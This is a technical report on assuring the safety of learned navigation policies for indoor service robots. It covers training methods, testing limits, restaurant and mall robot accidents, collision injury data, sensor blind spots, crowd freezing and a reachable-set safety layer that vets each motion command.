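# Safety assurance of learned navigation for mobile robots in occupied buildings

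## Learned navigation in buildings and the limits of testing

A service robot does useful work for people outside industrial production, such as carrying food to restaurant tables or supplies along hospital corridors. It moves through rooms full of furniture and people. Developers used to write its navigation software rule by rule, but increasingly they train it on data. Safety assurance means gathering evidence and using it to argue that the robot will not hurt people where it works. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop with 30 participants, calls the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved issue.

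### From one room to another

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision of the international standard on robot terms, defines navigation to include mapping, localisation, path planning and giving the direction of travel. A conventional robot does these jobs in separate programs. In *The Marathon 2*, Macenski, Martín and colleagues (2020) describe a complete system of this kind, which they tested on two robots in a university building.

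Before the trial, mapping software built a floor plan from laser readings. While moving, each robot measured distances with a laser scanner and a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in its image. A localisation program kept a large set of guesses about the robot's position on the map and gave more weight to those that best matched the latest laser readings. Once a second, a route planner searched the map for a short route to the goal that avoided obstacles. A local controller then converted the route into speed and turning commands for the wheels.

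The local controller does the steering in the everyday sense, since it picks the next movement many times a second. Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, explain an old and durable method, the dynamic window approach. The controller lists the speeds and turning rates that the motors can reach from the current motion; five speeds and nine turning rates make 45 candidates. It projects each candidate forward as an arc across the floor and gives the arc a score:

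$$\alpha \cdot \text{heading} + \beta \cdot \text{dist} + \gamma \cdot \text{vel}$$

*heading* measures how well the arc points the robot towards the goal, *dist* is the distance to the nearest obstacle along the arc, and *vel* is higher for faster arcs. The robot follows the best arc, and the controller starts again. Newer controllers plan a sequence of movements, and one of them works well when evaluating 1,000 candidate sequences 50 times a second.

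The two robots in the university building covered 37.4 miles in 22.8 hours among students, without a collision or an emergency stop. None of their steering was learned. The experimenters limited both robots to 0.45 m/s, well below their top speed, on a 300-metre route. The software also used a recovery manoeuvre 168 times, about once every eight minutes, mostly because students blocked the way or because a long, repetitive corridor full of people disrupted localisation. The result therefore supports a safety claim only for similar operating conditions, which include the building, people, speeds, loads and lighting. Operating at 1.5 m/s, or in a ward with patients on crutches, would require new evidence. Farrell and colleagues find that many autonomous systems are reliable only within carefully defined conditions.

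Training now mostly replaces the local controller, and often the map and the route planner as well, with a policy, the trained function that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Conventional software usually still works out where the goal lies relative to the robot and drives the motors. An engineer can look at the weight $\beta$ in the short formula above and predict that a larger value will keep the robot further from obstacles, but a trained network replaces that formula with millions of weights or more, few of which mean anything on their own.

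### How developers train a policy

In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce the movements of an expert, either a person or a planning program. When the robot then drives itself, a small error takes it slightly off the demonstrated paths, into positions the policy was not trained on, where it makes more errors. (A heading error of one degree, left uncorrected, puts a robot 17 cm off line after 10 m.) *NavOL* (Wei, Gu and Zhang, 2026) reduces this drift by collecting demonstrations while the policy is driving. At every step in the simulator, a planner with access to the full floor map computes the best path from the robot's current position, and the policy trains on that correction. The robot follows the policy's path with probability 0.8 and the planner's path otherwise. A second network scores proposed paths for safety. Its training target penalises points too close to an obstacle,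 but the distances come from a map of the walkable floor, so the score reflects clearance from walls and furniture far more than clearance from people.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an expert. The policy tries movements in simulation, a formula assigns rewards and penalties, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the movements that earned more. *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* (Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy this way for about 75 million steps. Its formula rewards progress and arrival, and penalises collisions, getting in the way of a person's predicted path, and being within 2 m of anyone. The last penalty applies for each person and is proportional to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres. This factor is 0.61 at half a metre and 0.37 at one metre. Because the penalties are only subtracted from the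 total reward, a policy can, depending on the weights, score well by brushing past someone to arrive sooner. *Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy with the same reward design for the routine stretches of a journey.

HUMA, the system built by Ahmadi and colleagues, hands control to a vision-language model when people have come too close too often in the last few steps. Such a model is trained on images and text together, and it can detect which way people are facing or that several of them form a group, which a policy working from depth images tends to miss. It receives a depth image coloured by distance and a text description of the goal, and returns a plan of eight movements. Each call takes about 2.4 seconds, long enough for a robot moving at 0.45 m/s to travel 1.1 m and a person walking at 1.3 m/s to cover more than 3 m. Ahmadi and colleagues also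 report that, after dealing correctly with the immediate situation, the model repeatedly fills the remaining steps of the plan with "forward".

The methods can be combined. *X-NavDP* (2026), for instance, starts from a pretrained navigation policy and improves it through online interaction, on the grounds that imitation alone limits a policy to what its demonstrations cover.

In the 2025 competition that Xiao and colleagues entered, with 16 teams and about 500 simulated test runs, the winning navigation policy reached the goal in 66% of runs and hit a simulated person in 32.4%. A collision ended the run as a failure, but the ranking formula had no separate term for collisions. The team with the lowest collision rate, 30.8%, finished tenth. The scenes were crowded and designed to be difficult, and the research systems lacked the protective equipment of a commercial robot. Even so, this kind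 of ranking measures competence at the task, and a buyer concerned about injuries would have to check the collision rates separately.

### The closed loop

A run is one trip by the robot, simulated or real, from start to goal or failure. During a run, the policy's outputs affect its later inputs, which engineers call a closed loop. For example, the robot turns left, and its camera now points at a doorway that was out of view. A woman in the doorway notices the robot and stops, so the next depth image shows her standing still when she might otherwise have been moving.

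In the university trial, for example, a robot met a group of students in a crowded hallway at the start of classes, slowed, and steered around two of them. The third student paused and let it through. Then someone else walked across, and the robot corrected its course again. Macenski and colleagues rightly count this as a success for their software, but the student who waited deserves part of the credit. The same software might have performed differently in a hallway where nobody gave way.

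The time a model takes to compute is also part of the control loop. Ahmadi and colleagues obtained their best results with a simulator that paused while the vision-language model was computing. Under that condition, HUMA reached the goal in 62.1% of runs and hit a person in 34.5%. When the simulation kept running, success fell to 56.9% and runs with a human collision rose to 40.2%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 174 runs. If so, the differences are nine successful runs and ten runs with a collision, which could be due to chance. Worse results are still to be expected in the second condition, because real people keep walking while the model computes. The demonstration on a physical robot also relied on an external motion-capture system to locate people, and an ordinary office has no such system.

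Recorded sensor data can only partly test a navigation policy, because the robot and the people around it react to each other. If a developer feeds a month of recordings from a hospital to a new policy, the developer can see which movement the policy would choose at each recorded instant, but not what would have happened next, since the people were reacting to the original robot's movements. Finding that out requires complete runs with the new policy, and there are a great many possible runs.

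### Counting the inputs

A very simple robot might have seven distance sensors, each of which reports up to 1 m in steps of 1 cm. Each sensor can give 100 readings, so together they can give $100^7 = 10^{14}$ combinations. A computer that checks a million combinations a second would need $10^8$ seconds, or a little over three years, to check them all.

The policy also takes the position of the goal as input. If the goal can lie in any of 360 directions and at any of 100 distances, the number of possible inputs rises by a factor of 36,000 to $3.6 \times 10^{18}$, and the time to test them all rises to about 114,000 years. A thousand computers would reduce that to 114 years, but one more distance sensor would multiply the time by 100. With a depth camera, testing every input is infeasible, because an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with the same 100 distances per pixel, has $10^{20{,}000}$ possible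 values.

The count so far covers only single decisions and leaves out people. Suppose that after each movement the robot could receive only ten different observations, depending on its surroundings and the people in them. Twenty movements, which may be a few seconds of driving, would then allow $10^{20}$ different runs from one starting point.

Listing every input is hopeless, but a proof can cover a whole set of inputs at once. Suppose a policy drives forward only when the score $3x - 1$ is positive, where $x$ is the distance in metres to the obstacle ahead. For every $x$ from 0 to 0.2, the score lies between $-1$ and $-0.4$, so the robot never drives forward with an obstacle within 20 cm. Calculating the score at the two endpoints is enough to prove this for the entire interval, including the values that a list in centimetre steps would miss. A real network chains together many such calculations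 with nonlinear steps between them, and specialised solvers can sometimes complete the proof.

A proof requires a property, which is a precisely stated requirement that a policy satisfies or violates, such as "no forward movement with an obstacle within 20 cm". Farrell and colleagues give examples of requirements that are hard to state this precisely, including avoiding collisions with pedestrians and politely letting people pass where the culture expects it. A proof about whole runs also needs a mathematical description of how people move, and it does not apply to people who move differently. Proofs also assume that the sensor readings are correct. If a glass door returns no laser echo, the policy can satisfy the property while the robot drives into the door.

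In sampling, testers carry out some of the possible runs, count the failures and infer a failure rate for the rest. The inference is only as good as the sample's resemblance to conditions in the building. Sampling can cover lighting, carpets and inattentive visitors without the mathematical description a proof would need, but it may miss rare failures. The measured rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a high success rate does not establish that the robot kept every constraint on a particular occasion. For example, a robot may deliver a tray but force a patient against the wall on the way. Such violations are difficult to judge in bulk because, as *No Free Checker* (2026) observes in a survey of roughly 150 works, the physical world lacks the easy, well-defined checks available in mathematics and code.

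### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks that a system meets a stated requirement, by proof or by sampling, which differ in strength. Validation checks that the system and its requirements are adequate for real use among people. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils its requirements, and validation as confirming that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use.

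Suppose a hospital requires its robot to stay 50 cm from every person the sensors detect. Engineers may verify this thoroughly and find no violation. Then a patient with a walking frame turns around, and the frame swings through the 50 cm gap. The robot complied with a requirement that was wrong for that corridor. More runs scored against the same rule would not have exposed the mistake, because each would have counted as a pass. Validating the requirement takes other evidence, such as observations of how patients move.

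Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets a standard or a law. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, stress that the body must be independent and that its assessment is legal, not scientific. A well-verified robot may still have no certificate. A certificate is therefore only as useful as the standard behind it, and they found that most standards at the time contained little or nothing on autonomy or uncertainty. A certified robot may contain a policy whose behaviour among people nobody has examined closely.

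How any of this affects people's safety depends on the case. The accident in which a restaurant robot burned a child bears on the most basic question, how an indoor robot comes to injure someone. The pedestrian study by Bosch and researchers in Munich examines whether the safety layer, a separate component that checks the policy's commands and can slow or stop the robot, can protect people whatever the policy commands. The work on 780 policies trained for one small robot concerns what a solver can establish about the trained function itself. The ROVER study examines what checking recorded runs against written rules can reveal.

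Statistical methods are needed to judge how strongly a long series of runs without failure supports a claim of safety. Trials with a leg-sensing robot provide some evidence of how far good behaviour among simulated people carries over to real ones. ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, and the EU Machinery Regulation set out what a manufacturer must show to obtain a certificate. Once the evidence has been collected, a method from York offers a way to combine proofs, test runs and judgements into a safety case, a structured argument that a particular robot is safe enough for a given use in a given corridor.

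## A child burned by a restaurant robot: how indoor robots harm people

### The accident in Pocheon

On the afternoon of 14 November 2026, a serving robot was carrying galbitang, a hot short-rib soup, along the aisle of a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea. A young boy walking towards it looked back for a moment, the robot kept moving, and they collided. Soup spilled onto his arm and caused second-degree burns. The press reports are based on the restaurant's security footage, which the broadcaster JTBC later showed, and on the account of the boy's guardian.

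The reports differ slightly about the moment of contact. In The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026), the boy walks into the robot while still looking behind him. In *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어…"형사 고소 진행중"* (김, 2026) and *서빙 로봇에 부딪친 아이, 갈비탕에 화상…“형사 고소 진행중”* (민, 2026), he turns round again to set off just as the robot arrives. In either version he had almost no time to react. None of the three reports gives the robot's speed or mentions whether it had begun to brake.

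The boy needed treatment twice in the first week, and the hospital wants to see him as an outpatient for a year. His guardian insists that he was not running or playing, and believes the accident happened because the robot had no cover over the food and did not carry the hot dishes low down. The guardian is negotiating with the restaurant's insurer and pursuing a criminal complaint. The Korea Daily also reports that people argued about the accident online, some blaming the guardian's supervision and others the lack of safety devices in a place full of children.

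The reports do not identify the robot's maker, sensors or navigation software. The robot may have used a trained policy or a conventional planner, so the accident is not evidence for or against learned navigation. It does show that an open tray of hot liquid and a child looking the wrong way are enough for a service robot to injure someone.

### What would have prevented the burn

The guardian asked for a cover. The robot might also have stopped earlier, driven more slowly or taken another route. Some invented but realistic numbers help to compare these options. Suppose the robot was moving at 0.6 m/s and the boy was walking towards it at 1.1 m/s, which *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) gives as a regular walking pace for a small child. If he looked behind him for one second, he and the robot would close a gap of 1.7 m.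 If the robot had stopped when he looked away, 0.6 m of that gap would have remained when he looked forward again, perhaps enough for him to notice the robot. If he had looked away for two seconds, he would have walked into the stationary robot, and the soup could still have spilled.

Halving the robot's speed does less than one might expect, because most of the closing speed is the boy's own. The gap closed in one second falls only from 1.7 m to 1.4 m. A slower robot does, however, need less distance to stop, and this matters for the soup. Stopping from 0.6 m/s within 10 cm takes a deceleration of

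$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{0.6^2}{2 \times 0.1} = 1.8\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

or about 0.18 of gravity. The surface of the soup tilts in the same proportion, so in a bowl 20 cm wide it climbs about 1.8 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. A full bowl would spill without any collision. Braking over 40 cm keeps the climb under half a centimetre, but the robot then has to react sooner.

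A test of the policy alone would show whether the robot keeps to one side of the aisle and, if the test includes a child who walks without looking, how the robot stops. It would probably treat the top speed as fixed, since a separate component often enforces it. *Rubbing Shoulders With Mobile Service Robots* (Dayoub, Morris and Corke, 2015) describes a 75 kg robot in a university building with a microcontroller that capped its speed at 0.4 m/s, whatever the navigation software requested. The restaurant decides whether robots should use a busy aisle at all.

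A simulator that records only contacts does not test the cover, so it gives the same score to a robot carrying open soup and to one carrying napkins. A good cover could have prevented the burn even if the robot and the boy had moved exactly as they did.

### Blows, falls and crushing

Without the soup, the boy might have suffered only a bump. The best evidence on injuries from the collision itself comes from Paez-Granados and Billard, who drove a robot along a rail into dummies at a Swiss car-testing centre. The robot weighed 60 kg on its own, similar to a commercial delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. One target represented a child of three to five (15 kg, 1.05 m tall) and the other an average American man (81.5 kg, 1.8 m).

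For blows to the head they used the head injury criterion, a measure from car safety:

$$\text{HIC}_{15} = \max_{t_2 - t_1 \le 0.015\,\text{s}} \; (t_2 - t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity, and the formula is applied to the stretch of up to 15 milliseconds that gives the highest value. The exponent gives hard knocks far more weight than gentle ones. A steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds gives about 418, while 30 g for the same time gives only 74. In the results below, "serious" means level 3 or worse on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and car testers use to grade injuries.

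| Impact speed, 133 kg robot | Child's head, HIC | Serious head injury, child | Serious chest injury, child | Shin fracture, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | very low risk | no significant risk | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | very low risk | no significant risk | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 14% | 50.8% | 33.2% |

The speeds in the table are closing speeds. The highest is for a person walking at 1.6 m/s toward a robot moving at 1.5 m/s. The speeds invented for Pocheon would give a closing speed of 1.7 m/s, slightly above the middle row. The percentages are rough because each is usually based on a single impact. The child's figures also come from scaled-down adult injury data, because there are few data on injured children.

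Making the robot lighter would not reduce the risk to the head much. The effect of mass in a collision between two free bodies depends on their reduced mass $m = (1/m_r + 1/m_h)^{-1}$, where $m_r$ is the mass of the robot and $m_h$ that of the head. The dummy's head weighs 2.7 kg, so $m$ is 2.4 kg for a 20 kg robot and 2.7 kg for a 200 kg one. This is why the risk to the head hardly changed with the robot's mass above 20 kg in simulations by Paez-Granados and Billard. The chest was more sensitive, with a 32.4% risk of serious injury from the 60 kg robot at 3.1 m/s. Covering the robot in rubber helped the head far more, reducing the injury measure by up to 93% in the simulation.

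In the same simulation, a small child's skull has a 5% chance of fracture when hit at 1.41 m/s, which is plausible as a cautious limit. The simulation also predicts concussion at 0.15 m/s, which is hard to believe because an object reaches that speed after falling about 1 mm, and toddlers bump their heads harder than that every day. The dummy tests don't support such a low threshold, although they could not measure injuries inside the skull.

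The fall after a collision may be worse than the collision. A head that drops freely through one metre hits the floor at 4.4 m/s, faster than any impact in the table, and this speed hardly depends on how gently the robot pushed. The landing on concrete would probably have caused a serious head injury in seven of the 14 trials with the child dummy and in one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell. But a dummy cannot put out a hand or take a step to recover its balance, so these trials do not show how often a nudge would knock over a real person. A healthy adult who sees the robot coming may stay upright when an older person with poor balance would fall. Older people's bones also break more easily, and the study estimates that the risk of a shin fracture after age 70 is 1.7 to 1.9 times the baseline.

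Crushing differs from a blow because the person cannot move away. A robot that pins someone against a wall can keep pushing for as long as its motors run, and its full mass then contributes to the injury. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes earlier tests in which a 200 kg robot without contact sensing drove into a child dummy fixed to a wall, at 2 and 6 km/h. The testers applied head and neck injury criteria, which capture a sudden blow well but are a poor guide to the effects of steady pressure on a chest or foot.

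### The Knightscope collision

In July 2016 a K5 security robot, 1.5 m tall and weighing 136 kg, collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. His mother said the robot hit his head and knocked him face down, then kept moving forward. According to *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016), it ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break.

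Knightscope, the manufacturer, gave a different account. In a statement reproduced in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016), the company said that the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him, and that he then ran backwards into its front quarter, "at which point the machine stopped", and fell. It apologised for a "freakish accident". The shopping centre suspended its robots pending an investigation (The Stanford Daily, *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall*, 2016).

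The company's descriptions do not quite agree. KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* gives the company's summary of the robot's video, in which the robot veers away and stops before the boy looks back at his parents and runs into it. If that order is right, the robot achieved passive safety, meaning it was at rest before the collision, but the boy still fell and hurt himself. Even when stationary, a 136 kg robot is a hard obstacle in a place that was clear a minute earlier. For people who walk into it, rounded edges and soft surfaces matter more than the navigation software.

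The failure is much worse in the mother's account, in which the robot knocked the child down and kept driving over him. Knightscope said that the robot's sensors registered no vibration and that its motors did not fault as they would on meeting an obstacle, presumably as evidence that the robot had not struck anything. This does not firmly rule out the mother's account, because a child of that age weighs less than a tenth as much as the robot, and a contact sensor that responds to walls may not respond to him.

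Knightscope also pointed to 25,000 miles of driving without a reported incident. But the parents recalled a security guard telling them that the same robot had hurt another child days before. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, but Knightscope's record would not include incidents that went unreported.

### What the sensors miss

Many indoor robots rely on a laser scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane, so they cannot detect or avoid anything lower. On the robot that Dayoub and colleagues used, the plane was about 30 cm above the floor. The robot had little trouble with people walking, but late in the semester students sat in the corridors with their legs stretched out below the beam. In a campus bookshop, the robot bumped into low shelves that the scanner also missed.

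Overhanging objects cause the opposite error. The laser measures distance only at its own height, so a bookcase with a recess at that height appears further away than its shelves are. A table can look like four thin legs with free space between them, and a tall robot may then drive its upper half into the tabletop or into someone leaning over the table.

Dayoub and colleagues added a depth camera at a height of 1.3 m, tilted slightly downwards, to cover these gaps. This solved most of the problem, but the two sensors together still could not detect objects lower than 30 cm within about 2 m of the robot. A foot that enters this zone from the side, after the camera's view has moved past that spot, is still at risk. The robot's bumpers would cut the motors only on contact.

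Some surfaces besides glass keep sensors from measuring distance correctly. In one exhibition hall where the robot worked, the laser beam passed through slotted walls. Large touch screens in the same hall gave off infrared light that blinded the depth camera, which returned no distance for a flat wall. The university trials addressed this by combining sensors that work on different physical principles, so that one surface is less likely to make them all fail.

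In the risk assessment for the university building, the worst outcome was the 75 kg robot falling down a stairwell onto someone. The team did not trust the navigation software to prevent this, so they laid magnetic strips under the carpet and stuck reflective tape to the ceiling one metre before the stairs. They wired the sensors that detected these markers directly into the emergency stop, which also triggered if a wire broke.

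Testers can check such hazards directly, but a sensor that works during a test may still be too unreliable to protect a child from a robot. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes tests of an underpass-cleaning robot at the edge of a staircase and with a black cylinder standing in for a person. The robot passed both. A park-cleaning robot in the same project detected most test objects, but it had no safety-rated camera, meaning one whose maker has shown that it reliably detects its own faults. The project team therefore treated the robot's collision avoidance as a useful but uncertified function.

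No sensor on the robot can see around a corner. Suppose a wall hides a woman until she is 1.5 m away, walking at 1.5 m/s towards a robot that is moving towards her at 0.5 m/s. They will meet in 0.75 seconds. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues drove a robot through a university cafeteria, and it needed half a second to stop from just 0.3 m/s. A robot therefore has to slow down or swing wide before it reaches the corner, before it can detect anyone, and a policy trained mostly in open rooms may never have learned to do this.

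### The freezing robot problem

Making a robot stop whenever it is unsure, as a safety measure, can leave it unable to move through a crowd. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) showed that once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot freezes or makes pointless evasive movements, even though a person would find a way through.

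One cause is that uncertainty grows the further ahead a planner predicts. A planner that predicts each person's movement separately might estimate a walker's sideways speed with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. Three seconds ahead, the standard deviation in position is 0.9 m. If the planner keeps clear of two standard deviations on either side, it treats a strip 3.6 m wide as occupied. That is wider than most corridors, so one pedestrian is enough to block the robot's way.

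Better prediction makes the strip narrower but does not solve the problem, because the planner must also account for how people respond to the robot. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of people who approach shoulder to shoulder. A planner with perfect knowledge of their present course finds no gap between them and tries to go round the whole group, even though they would part to let the robot through, as they do for one another.

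Trautman and Krause's answer was to predict the paths of the robot and the people jointly. Their model starts with a separate forecast for everyone, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d/(2h^2)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls to $1-\alpha$ when they would collide. Combinations in which everybody gives way a little are therefore the most probable, and the robot follows its own part of the best one.

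Trautman and colleagues tested the idea in 488 runs of 6 m each through lunchtime crowds. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe. The planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 for the full cooperative version and 28% of 89 for a simpler cooperative version.

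The separate predictions made the robot more cautious. It found no safe path through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, but it could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. In one run it struck a wall while trying to make way for people.

A third planner, based on the dynamic window approach, slowed down or stopped whenever it forecast too high a risk. It was always safe by the experimenters' definition, so it would have ranked first on safety alone. But it made no progress when the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre (11 people in the 20 m² test area).

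The cooperative planner relies on people to make room, which they can do only if they notice the robot. The cafeteria trial could not fully expose this weakness. The robot was originally a low base with a laptop on top, and diners could hardly see it unless the crowd was thin. The team had to build it up to the size of a human torso and give it a sun hat. Signs at the doors also announced the robot, and an operator walked close by. The boy in Pocheon was looking the other way and could not have made room for any robot. A robot that expects people to give way must still be able to stop for those who do not.

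Later work used learned navigation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians are heading, marks out the area where the robot would probably get stuck, and steers it away early. A policy trained by reinforcement learning handles the remaining collision avoidance. The paper reports that freezing fell by more than 80% in its difficult scenarios. This is a real gain, but it doesn't establish what the robot does in the cases that remain.

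A crowd can also disrupt localisation by hiding every landmark (*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, 2018). Dayoub's robot repeatedly tried to plug itself into the corner of a vending machine next to its charger, typically after people waiting for the lift had crowded round it.

### Blocked exits and startled passers-by

A frozen robot is an obstacle. At a public exhibition that drew about 24,000 visitors, Dayoub and colleagues' robot had little room to move for most of the day and covered only 987 m. It would have run out of power on the way to its charger if somebody had not escorted it. A frozen robot could hold up a bed in a hospital corridor or block the way out in a fire.

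The university first asked for a robot that would recognise the fire alarm, move away from any exit and shut down. The team declined because the robot could only move away safely if it knew where it was, which they could not guarantee. Instead, they kept the robot out of the areas in front of emergency exits at all times and taught the fire wardens to press its stop button and push it aside.

A robot can harm someone without touching them. In March 2026 a woman in her seventies was walking along a street in Macau, looking at her phone, when she noticed a humanoid robot close behind her. She complained of a pounding heart and went to hospital, but later returned home without serious problems. *(영상)“춤추다 접시 날려” 서빙 로봇, 소름돋는 돌발 행동…직원들 ‘질질’* (이, 2026) reports that the robot had been unable to pass her on the narrow path and had stopped without hitting her. The case is not evidence about autonomous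 navigation, because staff were partly steering the robot by remote control, according to 아시아경제's *"전원 버튼 어딨어"…美 훠궈 식당서 로봇 난동에 직원들 '진땀'*. But an indoor robot that waits silently behind a patient with a walking frame could cause the same fright, and perhaps a fall.

People nearby also need a quick way to stop a robot. That same month, a dancing humanoid at a hot pot restaurant in California swept dishes off the tables while staff held on to it and searched a phone for the controls. Nobody was hurt. According to Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, the company said the robot had not malfunctioned but was closer to the diners than usual. By that account, the robot was outside its operating conditions and did not change its behaviour in response.

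Guessing which way a robot will go is also an everyday problem. Two people who meet in a corridor exchange glances and small shifts of weight and still sometimes step to the same side, and a robot gives fewer clues. Trautman and colleagues noticed that people could not tell whether a robot at a complete standstill had switched off or was waiting for them. Their cooperative robot kept turning on the spot while it looked for a gap, which made it easier to understand. One diner worked out what it was doing and stepped round with it, staying in front of it.

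## A safety layer that can stop the robot: the Bosch and Munich pedestrian study

A trained policy can command almost any movement the motors allow, but the robot can run into someone only if it reaches them before it has stopped. If a separate component always brakes the robot in time, the policy cannot cause such a collision, whatever its weights are. This is the best argument for guarding the policy with a safety layer instead of trying to prove the policy itself safe. Engineers can keep the layer small enough to check thoroughly, and their check stays valid when a developer retrains the policy.

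Recent navigation policies need some kind of safeguard. *CARE* (2025) tested ViNT and NoMaD, two policies that steer by camera images alone. Both reached the goal without a collision in all ten runs in a familiar environment, but they did worse among unfamiliar obstacles and when people stepped into the robot's path. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) reports that models of this type often fail to avoid collisions in the real world.

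### Laser scanners and protective fields

In 2017, Liu, Roehm and colleagues from Bosch's research department and the Technical University of Munich published *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*. They explained that most production robots relied on hardware such as certified laser scanners because it is hard to convince a safety body that software is safe, and it gets harder as the software becomes more complex.

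*Operating Instructions nanoScan3 Pro I/O* (2024), a manual from the sensor manufacturer SICK, describes how such a scanner works. A rotating mirror sends infrared pulses across a flat fan of up to 275°, and the device calculates distances from the time each echo takes to return. An engineer defines a protective field around the robot, up to 3.0 m deep. When anything enters it, the scanner switches off its safety outputs and the robot stops. A warning field can reach 10 m and slow the robot earlier, but SICK does not count it as a safety function. The scanner responds the same way to a leg and a waste bin, so it does not depend on recognising people.

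The protective field must be longer than the robot's stopping distance, which includes the distance covered while the scanner and the controller react. SICK then adds supplements for measurement error, nearby reflectors and worn brakes, and up to 15 cm for the foot, which sticks out in front of the shin that the laser hits. If the field is too small, even a certified scanner gives little protection. The German accident insurers' association (DGUV) found in *Using laser scanners* (2015) that users often ignored these supplements or did not understand how the scanner worked.

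A certified laser scanner that scans a flat plane still has blind spots. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* describes a certified ultrasonic sensor that detects people in three dimensions. The manufacturer gives a dangerous failure rate below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, or about one failure in 760 years of continuous operation. That rate covers only faults in the sensor, so it excludes cases where the robot brakes too late because its designers misjudged how people move.

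Designers have to assume something about how people will move, and the usual assumptions are extreme. SICK's calculation for vehicles includes the vehicle's speed but not the person's, on the assumption that the person "recognizes the danger and stands still". That assumption did not hold for the boy in Pocheon, who was looking the other way. According to Liu and colleagues, designers who follow ISO 13482 usually assume that people always move at full speed. The robot must then stop for anyone inside a large circle, even a person walking away from it.

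Slow vehicles can operate with a small protective field. *The ILIAD Safety Stack*, by Molina, Mannucci and colleagues, describes warehouse trucks limited to 0.3 m/s. The lowest of their five safety layers is a certified scanner that cuts the motor power and applies the brake as soon as anything comes within 0.4 m. Molina and colleagues regard stopping for every obstacle as safe but very inefficient, so the layers above are meant to make such stops rare, for example by planning routes that go with the usual flow of people. A speed of 0.3 m/s would be far too slow for a robot that has to keep pace with people in a corridor.

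### Checking each command

Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed field with a calculation based on each person's current motion. Their planner used the dynamic window approach, which is not learned. But the check receives only the resulting speed and turning rate, so it would work the same way on commands from a trained policy.

The calculation uses reachable sets. A reachable set contains all the positions a person or robot could occupy at a given moment under stated limits on motion. At every time step, the safety layer does the following:

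1. It takes the proposed command and adds a braking manoeuvre that begins one time step later and brings the robot to a stop.
2. It computes the robot's reachable sets from now until the stop, allowing for the robot's shape and errors in its estimated position.
3. It computes the reachable sets of every tracked pedestrian over the same period.
4. If the robot's set and a pedestrian's set never overlap at the same moment, it sends the command to the motors and stores the braking manoeuvre. Otherwise it rejects the command and continues with the braking manoeuvre it accepted last.

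In symbols, the layer accepts a command if, for every pedestrian,

$$R_{\text{ped}}(t) \cap R_{\text{rob}}(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t \in [0, t_{\text{stop}}].$$

This condition gives passive safety. The sets only have to be separate at each moment, so the robot may drive through a spot that a pedestrian has just left.

The stored manoeuvre extends the safety proof from one step to the next. The robot starts at rest, and whenever it accepts a command, it has a way to stop that avoids the pedestrians for every movement they could make. If the next command fails the check, the robot can still stop safely that way, because the earlier sets already covered whatever the pedestrians have done since. If a new command passes while the robot is braking, it drives on without first coming to a standstill.

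*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) shows in simulation that a safety check can fail badly if it considers only the robot's next position. The robot had limited acceleration and moved among ten stationary obstacles. The check required it to be clear of obstacles two steps of 0.01 s ahead. The robot crashed in 87% to 93% of the trials. At 1.5 m/s, a robot travels 3 cm in two such steps but needs 75 cm to stop if it brakes at 1.5 m/s², so the check detects an obstacle too late for any command to prevent a crash.

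### How far a walker can get in 1.1 seconds

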